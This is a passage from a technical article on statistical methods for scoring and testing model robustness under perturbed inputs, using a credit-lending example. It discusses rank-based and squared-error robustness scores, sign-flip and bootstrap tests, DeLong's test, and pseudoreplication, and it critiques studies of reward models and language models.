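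Software does not always follow the published formula. safeai multiplies each gap by the original prediction at that position, as a share of the total, and divides the sum by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Giudici's slides include this as a second form of the measure. For the four applicants above, it gives 0.92 for the middle swap, 0.28 for the outer swap and 0.2 for a complete reversal. Auricchio and colleagues also weight the gaps in one variant, but they use the same weights in the denominator, which brings the scores back to 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Analysts who compare RGR values from different programs should check which version each program uses.

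Ties can also distort RGR. Tree models often give many applicants exactly the same risk, and safeai breaks ties by the order of the rows in the file. If a perturbation makes all the predictions equal and the file happens to list applicants from lowest to highest original risk, RGR will be 1, although the model no longer distinguishes between them. Shuffling the rows beforehand prevents this.

Auricchio and colleagues tried the measure on models that predict the environmental, social and governance scores of 1,062 small and medium-sized firms. When they predicted each score separately, RGR averaged between 0.91 and 0.97 for both a linear regression and a neural network. However, they added the noise to the predictions rather than to the inputs, so these results cannot show how either model would respond to a wrong input.

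### Scores based on squared changes

Babaei and Giudici propose a different score in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, because RGR ignores changes in the predicted values when the order stays the same. They adapt R-squared, which usually measures how much of the variation in the outcomes a model explains. Their robustness version puts the original predictions in the place of the outcomes:

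R-squared version = 1 − Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢₖ)² / Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average true outcome in the test sample. The score is 1 if no prediction changes, and it has no lower limit.

TrustworthyMLR, the R package that contains the robustness score function, uses a close relative. For each copy it calculates

normalised-error score = 1 − (average of (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢₖ)²) / (variance of the original predictions)

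It then replaces any negative result with 0.

With an average outcome of 0.25, the four applicants get the following scores. For ArPPV, lower is better.

| Change to the predictions | RGR | R-squared version | Normalised-error score | ArPPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle two swapped | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Lowest and highest swapped | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All halved | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

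For the halved predictions, the squared changes add up to 0.075 and the denominator of the R-squared version is 0.05, so the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The two scores based on squared changes differ here mainly because the sample is tiny and R divides by n − 1 when it calculates a variance. With thousands of applicants, dividing by n − 1 would hardly matter.

They can also differ in large samples, because the R-squared version uses the average outcome where the normalised-error score uses the average prediction. Suppose the model underestimates everyone's risk and the average outcome is 0.45. The R-squared denominator rises from 0.05 to 0.21, and halving the predictions now gives a score of 0.64 instead of −0.5. The model is further from the truth but gets a higher robustness score, a flaw the normalised-error score doesn't have.

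Both scores depend less on the model than they seem to. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, noise of strength b changes the predictions by about b times their standard deviation. The normalised-error score is then about 1 − b², whatever the model's coefficients. That is 0.9975 at the package's default strength of 5%, and 0.91 at 30%. The example in the documentation is a linear model with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and any other weights would give nearly the same score. A score of 0.99 at the default strength therefore doesn't show that a model is unusually robust, and is slightly below the 0.9975 expected for a linear model.

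### One model, two verdicts

The two scores can differ widely on real data. In the bank-employee example, Babaei and Giudici fitted a linear regression that predicts each employee's salary growth from variables such as education, previous experience and time in the job. The model explained about 40% of the variation. After the tail swap, RGR was 0.7621 and the R-squared version was 0.0389.

They repeated the exercise with a model that predicts whether an employee's salary at least doubled. This model had an AUC of 0.75, and the two robustness scores were 0.7892 and 0.0593. The gap therefore also appears when a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome instead of an amount of money.

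Part of the gap comes from the scales. RGR is 0.5 for a random order, so 0.76 is only about halfway between random and unchanged. Most of the rest comes from squaring. The swap leaves most values alone but changes a few enormously, and squaring makes the R-squared version very sensitive to those few.

Babaei and Giudici describe the low score as consistent with their small sample, but the severity of the swap explains it better. For a linear model with a single input whose values are spread evenly between two limits, the swap changes 10% of the values, each by about 3.3 standard deviations, and the R-squared version of the score is about −0.08. With a bell-shaped input, whose extremes lie further out, it is about −0.76. Adding more inputs of the same kind makes no difference as long as they are unrelated. In this calculation, the score doesn't depend on the model's coefficients or the number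 of employees. The bank's inputs don't all fit these patterns, and an input with only two values, such as sex, raises the score. But this perturbation would give many linear models a score of roughly zero, so a score near zero is little evidence about this particular model.

RGR is the more relevant score for a bank that wants to know whose salary will grow most, because that depends on the ranking. It can miss a serious error in the predicted amounts, which matter if the bank is budgeting for next year's salaries.

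### Averaging over copies and strengths

A single copy depends on one draw of the noise, so the analyst averages over all K copies. If sₖ is the chosen score on copy k, then

mean robustness score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The average needs a full label, such as "mean retained AUC over 100 copies with 5% correlated noise" or "mean RGR over 100 copies". Without one, readers can't tell whether 0.95 measures performance or prediction stability. Reporting the spread of the K scores also helps, because the analyst can use it to estimate the standard error due to the noise.

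The analyst should score each copy before averaging, because averaging the predictions first lets changes in opposite directions cancel. The applicant who got 0.40 on one copy and 0.20 on another has an average prediction of 0.30, the same as the original value, and would appear stable.

Replacing negative scores with 0 also raises the average. Suppose two perturbed copies have normalised-error scores of 0.4 and −0.6. Their average is −0.1, but *Robustness Score Under Input Perturbation* changes the −0.6 to 0 before averaging and reports 0.2. The average therefore understates the errors on the worst copies, which matters most for the least stable models.

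A mean score applies to one perturbation strength. To cover several, the analyst can plot the score against the strength. TrustworthyMLR draws this plot under the name "Robustness Decay Curve". safeai plots RGR in the same way and summarizes the curve by the area under it (AURGR).

To calculate the area, safeai divides all the strengths by the largest one, so that the horizontal axis ends at 1, and joins the points with straight lines. Suppose RGR is 1 with no noise, 0.96 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.88 at 0.2. The area is

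0.5 × (1 + 0.96) / 2 + 0.5 × (0.96 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.95

For the same model, leaving out the strength of 0 removes the left half of the area and gives 0.46, while stopping at 0.1 gives 0.98. Areas are comparable only when they come from the same list of strengths, starting at 0.

Each point on safeai's curve comes from a single draw of noise, so an unlucky draw can make the curve dip at that point. An analyst who wants a mean robustness score at each noise strength has to rerun the function with different random seeds and average the results.

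safeai can also multiply the curve by the model's accuracy, measured by the AUC when the outcome is yes or no. This penalizes a stable but useless model, though not very clearly. A model that guesses but never changes its predictions gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A model that ranks everyone correctly until the noise makes its ranking random gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 at that strength. The lender would want to treat these two models very differently. Scoring the perturbed predictions against the true outcomes answers the question more directly when the outcomes are available.

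### What robustness scores add to unperturbed performance

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* comes close to arguing that accurate language models are always robust. If that were true of all models, a lender wouldn't need to test its model on perturbed inputs. The researchers gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging the tone of film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, the random characters in the prompt and a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed.

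Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, every model was right 95% to 97% of the time and gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of the questions. The researchers suggest that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis, since robustness is likely to improve along with performance.

Some of this link is built into the measure, because a model that answers 97% of questions correctly can rarely give conflicting answers. The researchers allow for this by calculating how often 24 independent answers would all agree by chance, which is 33% to 54% for the film reviews. But that calculation treats every question as equally hard. If most questions are easy for a model and a few are very hard, its answers will agree more often than the calculation predicts, even if the model isn't especially resistant to rewording.

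The 92.4% also comes from pooling six tasks on which average performance ranged from 45% to 97%. A lender has one task and wants to choose between models that perform about equally well on it. In one exception from the study, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model differed by one percentage point in performance on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

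The researchers also use results from ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation between performance and robustness across datasets was 0.91. This pattern does not hold within one of its datasets, on financial reports, where the weakest of 14 models scored only 0.04 for performance but had the highest robustness score, 0.63. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on each question varies, so a model that nearly always fails appears robust.

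The study tests rewording and similar changes to prompts, not noise in numerical records. On the Taiwanese credit data, the boosted trees had the best AUC before and after the perturbation, although the linear model's predictions changed less. Under the more severe sensor faults that Windmann and colleagues simulated, the models that were most accurate on clean data were often not the best. Performance on clean data may be a fair guide to how models will compare under small errors, but the lender still needs scores on perturbed data to find out how much accuracy its chosen model would lose.

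## Testing whether the drop in performance is larger than chance

A lender that has measured a performance drop still doesn't know whether other applicants would show one too. The null hypothesis is that the perturbation doesn't reduce the model's performance on average, across all applicants like those in the test sample and all draws of the noise. The test is one-sided because the lender is only concerned about a drop. When the measured drop is positive, a one-sided test gives about half the p-value of a two-sided one, so the lender should choose between them before seeing any perturbed scores.

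### The sign-flip test

Accuracy and mean squared error are averages over test cases, so each case has its own drop. For accuracy, a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a case that changes from right to wrong has a drop of 1. The sign-flip test has six steps.

1. For each test case i, subtract the result on the perturbed inputs from the result on the original inputs, and call the difference dᵢ. If there are several perturbed copies, average the case's perturbed results over the copies first.
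2. Average the dᵢ over all cases. This is the observed drop.
3. Toss a fair coin for each case, and reverse the sign of dᵢ if it lands heads. This has the same effect as swapping the labels "original" and "perturbed" for that case.
4. Average the new differences to get a reshuffled drop.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, typically 10,000, and count the reshuffled drops that are at least as large as the observed one.
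6. Calculate

p-value = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

For squared error, the subtraction in step 1 is reversed. The averaging in step 1 is needed because treating 100 copies of each of 1,000 applicants as 100,000 separate applicants would make the p-value far too small.

Suppose a lender tests one perturbed copy of 1,000 past applicants and gets these results:

| | Right on perturbed inputs | Wrong on perturbed inputs |
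|---|---|---|
| Right on original inputs | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong on original inputs | 22 | 78 |

Accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.882, a drop of 0.018. The difference is zero for 938 applicants, so the coin tosses don't change it. The other 62 have a difference of +1 or −1, and a reshuffled drop reaches 0.018 only if at least 40 of them are +1 after the tosses. This happens in about 150 of 10,000 reshuffles, so the p-value is about 151 / 10,001, or 0.015.

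For right-or-wrong results on a single copy, the analyst can skip the reshuffling and calculate the probability of at least 40 heads in 62 tosses of a fair coin, which is also 0.015. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend this calculation, a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test, in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They use it to check whether compressing a language model to reduce the computing resources it needs has made it less accurate.

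The two accuracies, 90.0% and 88.2%, come from the same 1,000 applicants, so much of the sampling variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An analyst who treated them as coming from two separate groups of 1,000 would get a p-value of about 0.10 and might dismiss the drop. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, with figures typical of compressed language models, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty of the drop by a factor of about 2.2.

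They also found that the number of changed results is a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. One compressed version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 9.0% of 25,282 questions, and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy (p-value 0.00002). Another version changed on 8.7% of the questions but gained 0.04 points (p-value 0.60). Running the uncompressed model a second time changed 1.3% of the results because of tiny rounding differences.

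### Why the formula adds 1

The 1s in the p-value formula count the real, unshuffled data as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that a test without them rejects true null hypotheses too often. With 20 reshuffles and a cutoff of 0.05, the false rejection rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 10,000 reshuffles it is 5.01%, so the correction hardly matters for a single test. But a geneticist who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 reshuffles each would get about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

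*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no reshuffle repeats another. Reshuffles generated by coin tosses can repeat, which makes the formula's p-values very slightly too large.

The formula also limits how small a p-value can be. *Unsupervised domain transfer* (Ahangarkiasari, Damgaard et al., 2026) used the same test with 10,000 flips to see whether further training helped a model recognize sleep stages in distorted recordings. It reported every p-value for the distortions as below 0.0001, the lowest value that 10,000 flips can give. The model's agreement with the reference labels rose by 0.03 in one condition and by 0.16 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Both gains had the same reported p-value, so readers can't tell from the p-values which gain was larger.

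The number of changed predictions also limits how small the p-value can be. If only four predictions change, all from right to wrong, four coin tosses would all land that way 1 time in 16, so the p-value is about 0.06. At least five predictions have to change before an accuracy test on one copy can give a p-value below 0.05.

### What the sign-flip test assumes

The test assumes that a case's two results are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of any outcome. A difference of +0.2 is therefore as likely as one of −0.2. For right-or-wrong results on one copy, this follows from the null hypothesis, because the differences can only be +1, 0 or −1 and average zero only if losses and gains are equally common.

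For other scores, exchangeability is a stronger condition than an average drop of zero. Suppose the lender scores each applicant by the probability the model gave to the true outcome, and a perturbation lowers this score by 0.01 for 99% of applicants and raises it by 0.99 for the remaining 1%. The average change is zero, but a sample of 100 applicants has a 37% chance of including none of the large gains. Every difference in the sample is then a small drop, almost no reshuffle produces an average drop as large, and the p-value is as small as the formula allows. The test would therefore reject the true hypothesis of zero average drop in about 37% of samples instead of 5%.

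A larger sample solves this problem. Among 10,000 applicants there would be about 100 large gains, and the reshuffled drops would vary about as much as the drops in real samples. The sign-flip test's error rate then stays close to 5%, even though the differences are lopsided. The same applies to accuracy averaged over many copies, where the differences are fractions and may not be symmetric either.

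Test cases also have to be independent of one another. If one person has three loans in the test sample, the analyst should toss one coin for all three.

### Adapting the test to the AUC

The AUC compares defaulters with repayers, so no single applicant has a drop in AUC. Instead of flipping signs, the analyst swaps predictions and recalculates both AUCs each time. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) does this to compare sets of predictions about twelve possible abnormalities in knee scans:

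1. Convert each set of predictions to ranks.
2. Toss a coin for each case, and swap its two ranks if the coin lands heads.
3. Recalculate the AUC of each set, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, here 1,000 times, and compare the results with the observed difference.

Using ranks puts the two sets of predictions on the same scale. If a perturbation raised every predicted risk by 0.2, the AUC would not change, but swapping the raw risks would mix high and low values for reasons unrelated to the applicants.

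In the earlier AUC example with five applicants, the perturbation moved one defaulter below one repayer, and the AUC fell from 5/6 to 4/6. The defaulter went from third lowest to second lowest, and the repayer from second to third. The other three kept their ranks, so only these two applicants' coin flips affect the result. If neither applicant is swapped, the drop is 1/6, and if both are, it is −1/6. If only one is swapped, the two are tied in both sets, so the drop is zero. One of the four arrangements matches the observed drop, so the p-value is 0.25.

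The knee study swaps all twelve findings of a scan together because findings in the same knee are related. A lender with several perturbed copies can likewise flip one coin per applicant, apply the result to every copy, and average the drop over the copies.

As the knee study points out, this test's null hypothesis is that the two sets of predictions are exchangeable within each scan, which could be false even if the AUCs are equal. A small p-value is therefore not quite evidence that the AUCs differ. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) shows that when an analyst compares a model's AUC between two separate groups of people, the reshuffled differences may vary more or less than the real ones would, which makes the p-value unreliable. The remedy is to divide each difference, real or reshuffled, by its own standard error before comparing them. The proof covers separate groups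 rather than two predictions for the same people, but the step takes little computation and seems a sensible precaution for paired predictions as well.

### The paired bootstrap

To bootstrap the drop, the computer keeps each applicant's original and perturbed results together in every redraw. In the example above, 10,000 redraws of the 1,000 applicants give the drop a standard error of about 0.008, and the middle 95% of the redrawn drops run from about 0.003 to 0.033.

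The redrawn drops cluster around 0.018, because that is the drop in the sample they come from. Counting how many of them reach 0.018 would give a p-value of about 0.5 whatever the data. A p-value needs the drops that would occur if the true drop were zero, so the analyst subtracts the observed drop from every redrawn one. The centred values then vary around zero, and

p-value = (1 + number of centred drops at least as large as the observed drop) / (1 + number of redraws)

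In the example, this means counting the redrawn drops of at least 0.036. The p-value is about 0.014, close to the sign-flip result.

A common shortcut is to take the share of redrawn drops that are zero or below, which is about 0.012 here. The two methods agree when the redrawn drops are spread evenly on either side of the observed drop. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap for measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Such measures are not simple averages over cases, but the computer can recalculate them on every redraw.

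The bootstrap also works for the AUC, and it doesn't require ranks or the assumption of exchangeability. If there are few defaulters, the analyst can redraw defaulters and repayers separately so that every redraw contains both.

However, redrawing cannot add applicants the sample missed. In the example with 100 small drops and no large gains, every redraw shows the same drop of 0.01, so the bootstrap also gives a tiny p-value.

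The analyst also has to decide whether to use the same noise in every redraw or generate new noise each time. Sokolov and colleagues tried both on the German loan records. Their results from using a single draw of noise for all 2,000 redraws applied only to that draw. RGR varied more between redraws when the noise was new each time, because the spread then included the randomness of the perturbation.

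### Ranking the original score among the perturbed ones

A simpler test needs only the overall scores. The analyst scores the original sample and K perturbed copies, then counts the copies that score at least as high as the original:

p-value = (1 + count) / (1 + K)

If the perturbation made no difference, the original score would be equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. Phipson and Smyth derive the same formula for tests that compare real data with simulated data.

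With 19 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which occurs when the original beats every copy. With 99 copies, the lowest is 0.01.

The test has a more serious limitation, which extra copies do not remove because they all contain the same applicants. Sokolov and colleagues note that once the test sample is fixed, the only randomness left comes from the perturbation. A small p-value therefore shows only that the noise lowers the score on these particular applicants.

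Suppose the sample has 150 applicants, and in every noisy copy the same three predictions change from right to wrong and the same one changes from wrong to right. Each copy then has two fewer correct predictions than the original. With 999 copies, the rank test gives a p-value of 0.001, while the sign-flip test gives about 0.31. Both p-values are correct, because the tests address different hypotheses. The noise does reduce the number of correct predictions for these 150 people, but three losses against one gain is weak evidence that it would do the same for others. A lender that will use the model on new applicants needs the sign-flip test or the bootstrap.

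### Formulas that avoid resampling

For some scores, statisticians have worked out the standard error directly. The usual method for the AUC is DeLong's test, from 1988. For each defaulter, it takes the share of repayers whom the model gave a lower risk. For each repayer, it takes the share of defaulters with a higher risk. Each set of shares averages to the AUC. The analyst finds how much each applicant's share falls under the perturbation, and calculates

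standard error of the drop = √(variance of the falls among defaulters / number of defaulters + variance of the falls among repayers / number of repayers)

The drop divided by this standard error is roughly normal in large samples, and a ratio above 1.645 gives a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

For the five applicants, one defaulter's share falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and one repayer's from 1 to 1/2, while the others stay the same. The AUC drops by 0.167, with a standard error of 0.236 and a p-value of 0.24. The p-value is close to the 0.25 from reshuffling, although a normal approximation is unreliable with five people. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* uses DeLong's test as its main test for the AUC. The knee study adds a version of DeLong's test, which does not assume exchangeability, as a check on the reshuffling.

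For rank scores such as RGR, analysts can use the jackknife, which leaves out each test case in turn and recalculates the score. With n cases,

standard error = √( (n − 1)/n × Σᵢ (score without case i − average of these scores)² )

Sokolov and colleagues cite a test that Giudici and Raffinetti built for comparing two models' rank accuracy in this way. A lender could use it to compare one model's accuracy before and after the perturbation. Testing RGR itself against a null hypothesis of "no drop" isn't useful. RGR equals 1 only if the ranking doesn't change at all, so even one reordering that noise can plausibly cause is enough to show that the true value is below 1. RGR's standard error is still useful for comparing the score with a threshold.

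For squared errors, *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* suggests the Diebold-Mariano test, which economists use to compare two forecasts. The test divides the average difference in squared error by its standard error. For independent test cases it is essentially a paired t-test, and the full version also allows for errors that are correlated over time. Babaei and Giudici mention a threshold of 1.96 (a two-sided test at 5%) but do not run the test on their bank data.

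The test also requires two errors for every case, but their robustness score uses only the squared change in the prediction. This squared change is never negative, so its average is above zero if any prediction changes. To test for a drop, the lender should compare each case's squared error before and after the perturbation, with both errors measured against the true outcome.

### Reward models with perturbed inputs

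*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the sign-flip test to 26 reward models. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model toward responses that people prefer. Each test example is a prompt with two responses, one of which is known to be better.

The researchers measured a reward model's confidence in the better response, which depends on the gap between the two scores:

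confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of better response − score of worse response))

If the right response scores 2.0 and the wrong one scores 1.0, the confidence is 0.73. If a perturbation changes the scores to 1.6 and 1.2, the confidence falls to 0.60. The right response still scores higher, so the model's accuracy would not change.

For each pair of responses, they subtracted the perturbed confidence from the original confidence. They divided the average difference by its standard error, then calculated a p-value by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. They also adjusted for the number of tests. They measured effect size as the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A model fails if the p-value is small and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user sets.

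Five perturbations altered the prompt and five altered the responses. On the chat questions, their results show the following numbers of models with a significant drop:

| Part altered | Perturbation | Models with a significant drop (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt | Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt | Random username added | 12 |
| Prompt | Random web link added | 13 |
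| Prompt | Typing errors | 11 |
| Responses | Longer version | 4 |
| Responses | Headings, lists and similar formatting | 9 |
| Responses | Synonyms | 20 |
| Responses | Translation | 22 |
| Responses | Translation, longer and formatted | 11 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of perturbation, but their detailed results show significant drops of both kinds for only 15. In total, 22 models had at least one significant drop. The drops were common on safety questions and much rarer on mathematics and programming questions.

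The model fails most clearly on the random username and web link, since neither affects which response is better. Translation is harder to judge. The researchers treat it as changing the form but not the meaning, but a person who asked a question in English might also be less sure which of two answers in another language is better, so some of the lost confidence could be reasonable.

The significance markers also do not match the effect sizes. One model's effect of 0.109 is marked significant, while another's effect of 0.192 is not. Both models answered the same questions, so the sample sizes are equal and the larger effect should normally have the smaller p-value. The adjustment for the number of tests may explain the mismatch, because its cutoff for each model depends on that model's other results.

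The researchers defend the sign-flip test by showing that the confidence differences were often far from normally distributed. For all ten perturbations, the sign-flip test's p-values had correlations above 0.85 with those of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, an older method based on ranks. The correlations with an ordinary t-test ranged from −0.02 to 0.71. Agreement with the Wilcoxon test does not check the assumption of exchangeability, because that test also assumes that gains and losses are symmetric under the null hypothesis. The low correlations with the t-test are surprising, since it usually agrees well with a sign-flip test built on the same statistic, except in small samples. They could result from comparing a two-sided t-test with one-sided tests.

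The team then checked whether the drops mattered in training. They chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two language models, one on clean data and one on perturbed data. GPT-5 judged which of the two gave better answers, with instructions to ignore style and language. The more a reward model's confidence had dropped in the test, the less often the language model trained on perturbed data won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is encouraging evidence that the test measures something that matters in practice. However, the correlation comes from only ten reward models at the two ends of the scale, and leaving out the middle tends to make a correlation look stronger.

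### Testing a language model for any change

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test a different null hypothesis, which is that a perturbation does not change a language model's answers at all. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing one answer before the perturbation with one after it shows little. Their method compares groups of answers:

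1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one.
2. Convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as an embedding, and calculate how similar the answers are to one another.
3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and perturbed answers. The effect size is the distance between these two sets of similarities.
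4. Pool all 2k answers, divide them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times.
5. Calculate the p-value as before, from the share of random divisions with a distance at least as large as the real one.

They reshuffle whole answers because similarities that involve the same answer are related to each other and so are not exchangeable.

In the main experiment, they asked nine models a health question, then repeated it with an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front. They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles, including a comedian and a child, to change them. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly matched this expectation. None of their eight results for medical roles was significant, while five of the eight for other roles were. For the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 results were significant for medical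 roles and 6 of 28 for the other roles.

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. But one of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the expected pattern as well as the large models did. Its answers changed significantly for three non-medical roles and for no medical role. Two more showed no significant change for any role, which could mean that their answers were stable or that the answers varied too much for the test to detect a shift.

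The results also depend on how the analyst measures meaning. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the embedding model from the main experiment, but all eight roles did with each of three other embedding models. Changing the distance measure had a similar effect. In one comparison, two roles produced significant changes under the main measure and all eight did under energy distance. These results do not support the researchers' description of the significance decisions as consistent across measures. When the null hypothesis is that nothing changes at all, a test with a sensitive enough measure will reject it for almost any perturbation.

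The method doesn't use correct answers, so it can't show whether a perturbation makes a model's answers worse. A perturbation that improved every answer would also produce a small p-value. The researchers partly address this in another experiment, where they asked models for advice on heart disease based on a patient's details. They changed some details that should affect the advice under British clinical guidelines, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group, and others that should not, such as the patient's name. They then measured how often the test detected each kind of change. With false alarms allowed for 1% of the irrelevant changes, the test detected the largest share of relevant changes when applied to Phi-3. At 5%, it detected the largest share when applied to Mistral 7B.

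Each p-value from this method also applies to only one prompt. Collecting more answers to that prompt makes its result more certain but does not show how the model would respond to other prompts. To test whether a perturbation makes a language model less accurate in general, an analyst needs many questions with known answers and a paired test on the results, as in the work of Kübler and colleagues.

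## How many perturbations, test cases and tests

Running more noisy copies of a lender's test sample reduces the uncertainty that comes from the noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from having tested only these applicants. The lender can make another copy in seconds but may have to wait years for another applicant whose outcome it knows, so it may run thousands of copies and overestimate the precision of the result.

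### Two sources of variation

Let dᵢₖ be the drop for applicant i on copy k, calculated as in the sign-flip test. If the computer draws separate noise for every applicant on every copy, the drop has three parts:

dᵢₖ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢₖ

The first part, μ, is the average drop among all applicants like these, which the lender wants to know. The second part, aᵢ, is the difference between applicant i's own long-run average drop and μ, and its variance is the between-case variance. The last part, eᵢₖ, is the random difference between the drop on copy k and applicant i's long-run average. Its variance, averaged over applicants, is the within-case variance.

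Averaging an applicant's drops over K copies leaves aᵢ as it was, because it is the same on every copy, but divides the variance of the last part by K. Averaging over n independent applicants then divides everything by n:

variance of the mean drop = (between-case variance + within-case variance / K) / n

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language models that answer each test question several times.

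In the earlier example, one noisy copy changed the results of 62 applicants out of 1,000, and the variance of the drops was 0.0617. Suppose that about 19% of applicants are close enough to the lender's cutoff for noise to change their result on about a third of the copies, and that the others never change. The between-case variance is then 0.0200 and the within-case variance 0.0417. With 20 copies, the variance of the mean drop is

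(0.0200 + 0.0417 / 20) / 1,000 = 0.0000221

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.0047. With one copy it would be 0.0079, and with infinitely many it would still be 0.0045.

### False replication

An analyst might instead treat the 20,000 results as coming from 20,000 separate applicants. Dividing the total variance of 0.0617 by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.0018, well under half the correct value. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Its effect on the p-value grows with the number of copies. The table shows this for a mean drop of 0.006 with the same variances.

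| Copies per applicant | Correct standard error | Correct p-value | Standard error from pooling | p-value from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0079 | 0.22 | 0.0079 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.0053 | 0.13 | 0.0035 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.0047 | 0.10 | 0.0018 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.09 | 0.0008 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

Ecologists who use simulations have met the same problem. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2013), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, warn that "one can literally choose the desired p-value by setting the number of runs". They cite a simulation of rocky reefs in which other researchers compared three assumptions about how lobsters hunt. With about 24,000 runs, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, yet those researchers concluded from the results that the choice of assumption had little effect.

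White and colleagues also object that the null hypothesis in such tests is known to be false, since the programmer gave each version of the model different rules. Both objections apply to a test that counts noisy copies as its sample, but they apply less to one that counts applicants, because the lender can't produce real applicants at will and doesn't know how the model would perform on other applicants.

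Reporting only the spread of scores across copies is a related mistake. In the example, the average over 20 copies has a standard error of 0.0014 from the noise alone, less than a third of the correct figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an extreme case in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Both give the same answers every time, so their scores don't vary between runs, but another 100 questions could easily move either score by five.

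Test cases can be false replicates too. Miller calculated standard errors for an Anthropic model on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for shared passages. The same problem arises when a lender's test data includes several loans per customer.

*DepthBenchCAD* (2026) gives a three-level formula for the variance of a benchmark that draws templates, generates programs from each template and checks several edited versions of each program. Checking more versions reduces only the last part of the variance, so testers can reduce the part due to differences between templates only by adding templates. Similarly, a lender whose loans come from six branches can't learn much about other branches by adding more loans from those six, or noisy copies of them.

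### When all cases share a draw

The formula changes if one random draw affects every applicant on a copy. A faulty import program might multiply all incomes by the same wrong exchange rate, or an analyst might accidentally reuse one random seed for every applicant. The luck of the draw then no longer averages out over applicants, and the variance has an extra term:

variance of the mean drop = between-case variance / n + shared variance / K + within-case variance / (n × K)

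Suppose the drop varies across draws of a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.01 (a variance of 0.0001). With 1,000 applicants and 20 draws, the standard error rises from 0.0047 to 0.0052. With 100,000 applicants and a single draw, the standard error is 0.010, and adding applicants would barely lower it. A sign-flip test or a bootstrap of the applicants misses this variance because neither redraws the shared error.

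*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes such a term for the prompt's wording, which all the questions in a test share. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals calculated without the shared terms contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals became narrower while the error from the choice of wording stayed the same.

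The size of the shared term varies widely between tests. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four prompt wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. On a safety test where other language models graded the answers, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8%.

A lender can look for a shared term by comparing the average drops on its K copies. If the noise is separate for each applicant, the variance of these averages should be about the within-case variance divided by n, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0065 in the example. If the averages vary much more than that, there is probably a shared term. The check needs dozens of copies, because a variance estimated from a few averages is very unreliable. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the run averages had about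 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers.

### A t-test over bootstrap resamples

Bootstrap redraws can produce false precision, as noisy copies can. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) trained models to label medical articles by type, such as randomized trial or case report. They compared three training methods meant to stop the model from relying on an article's topic against a baseline model on 33,205 test articles.

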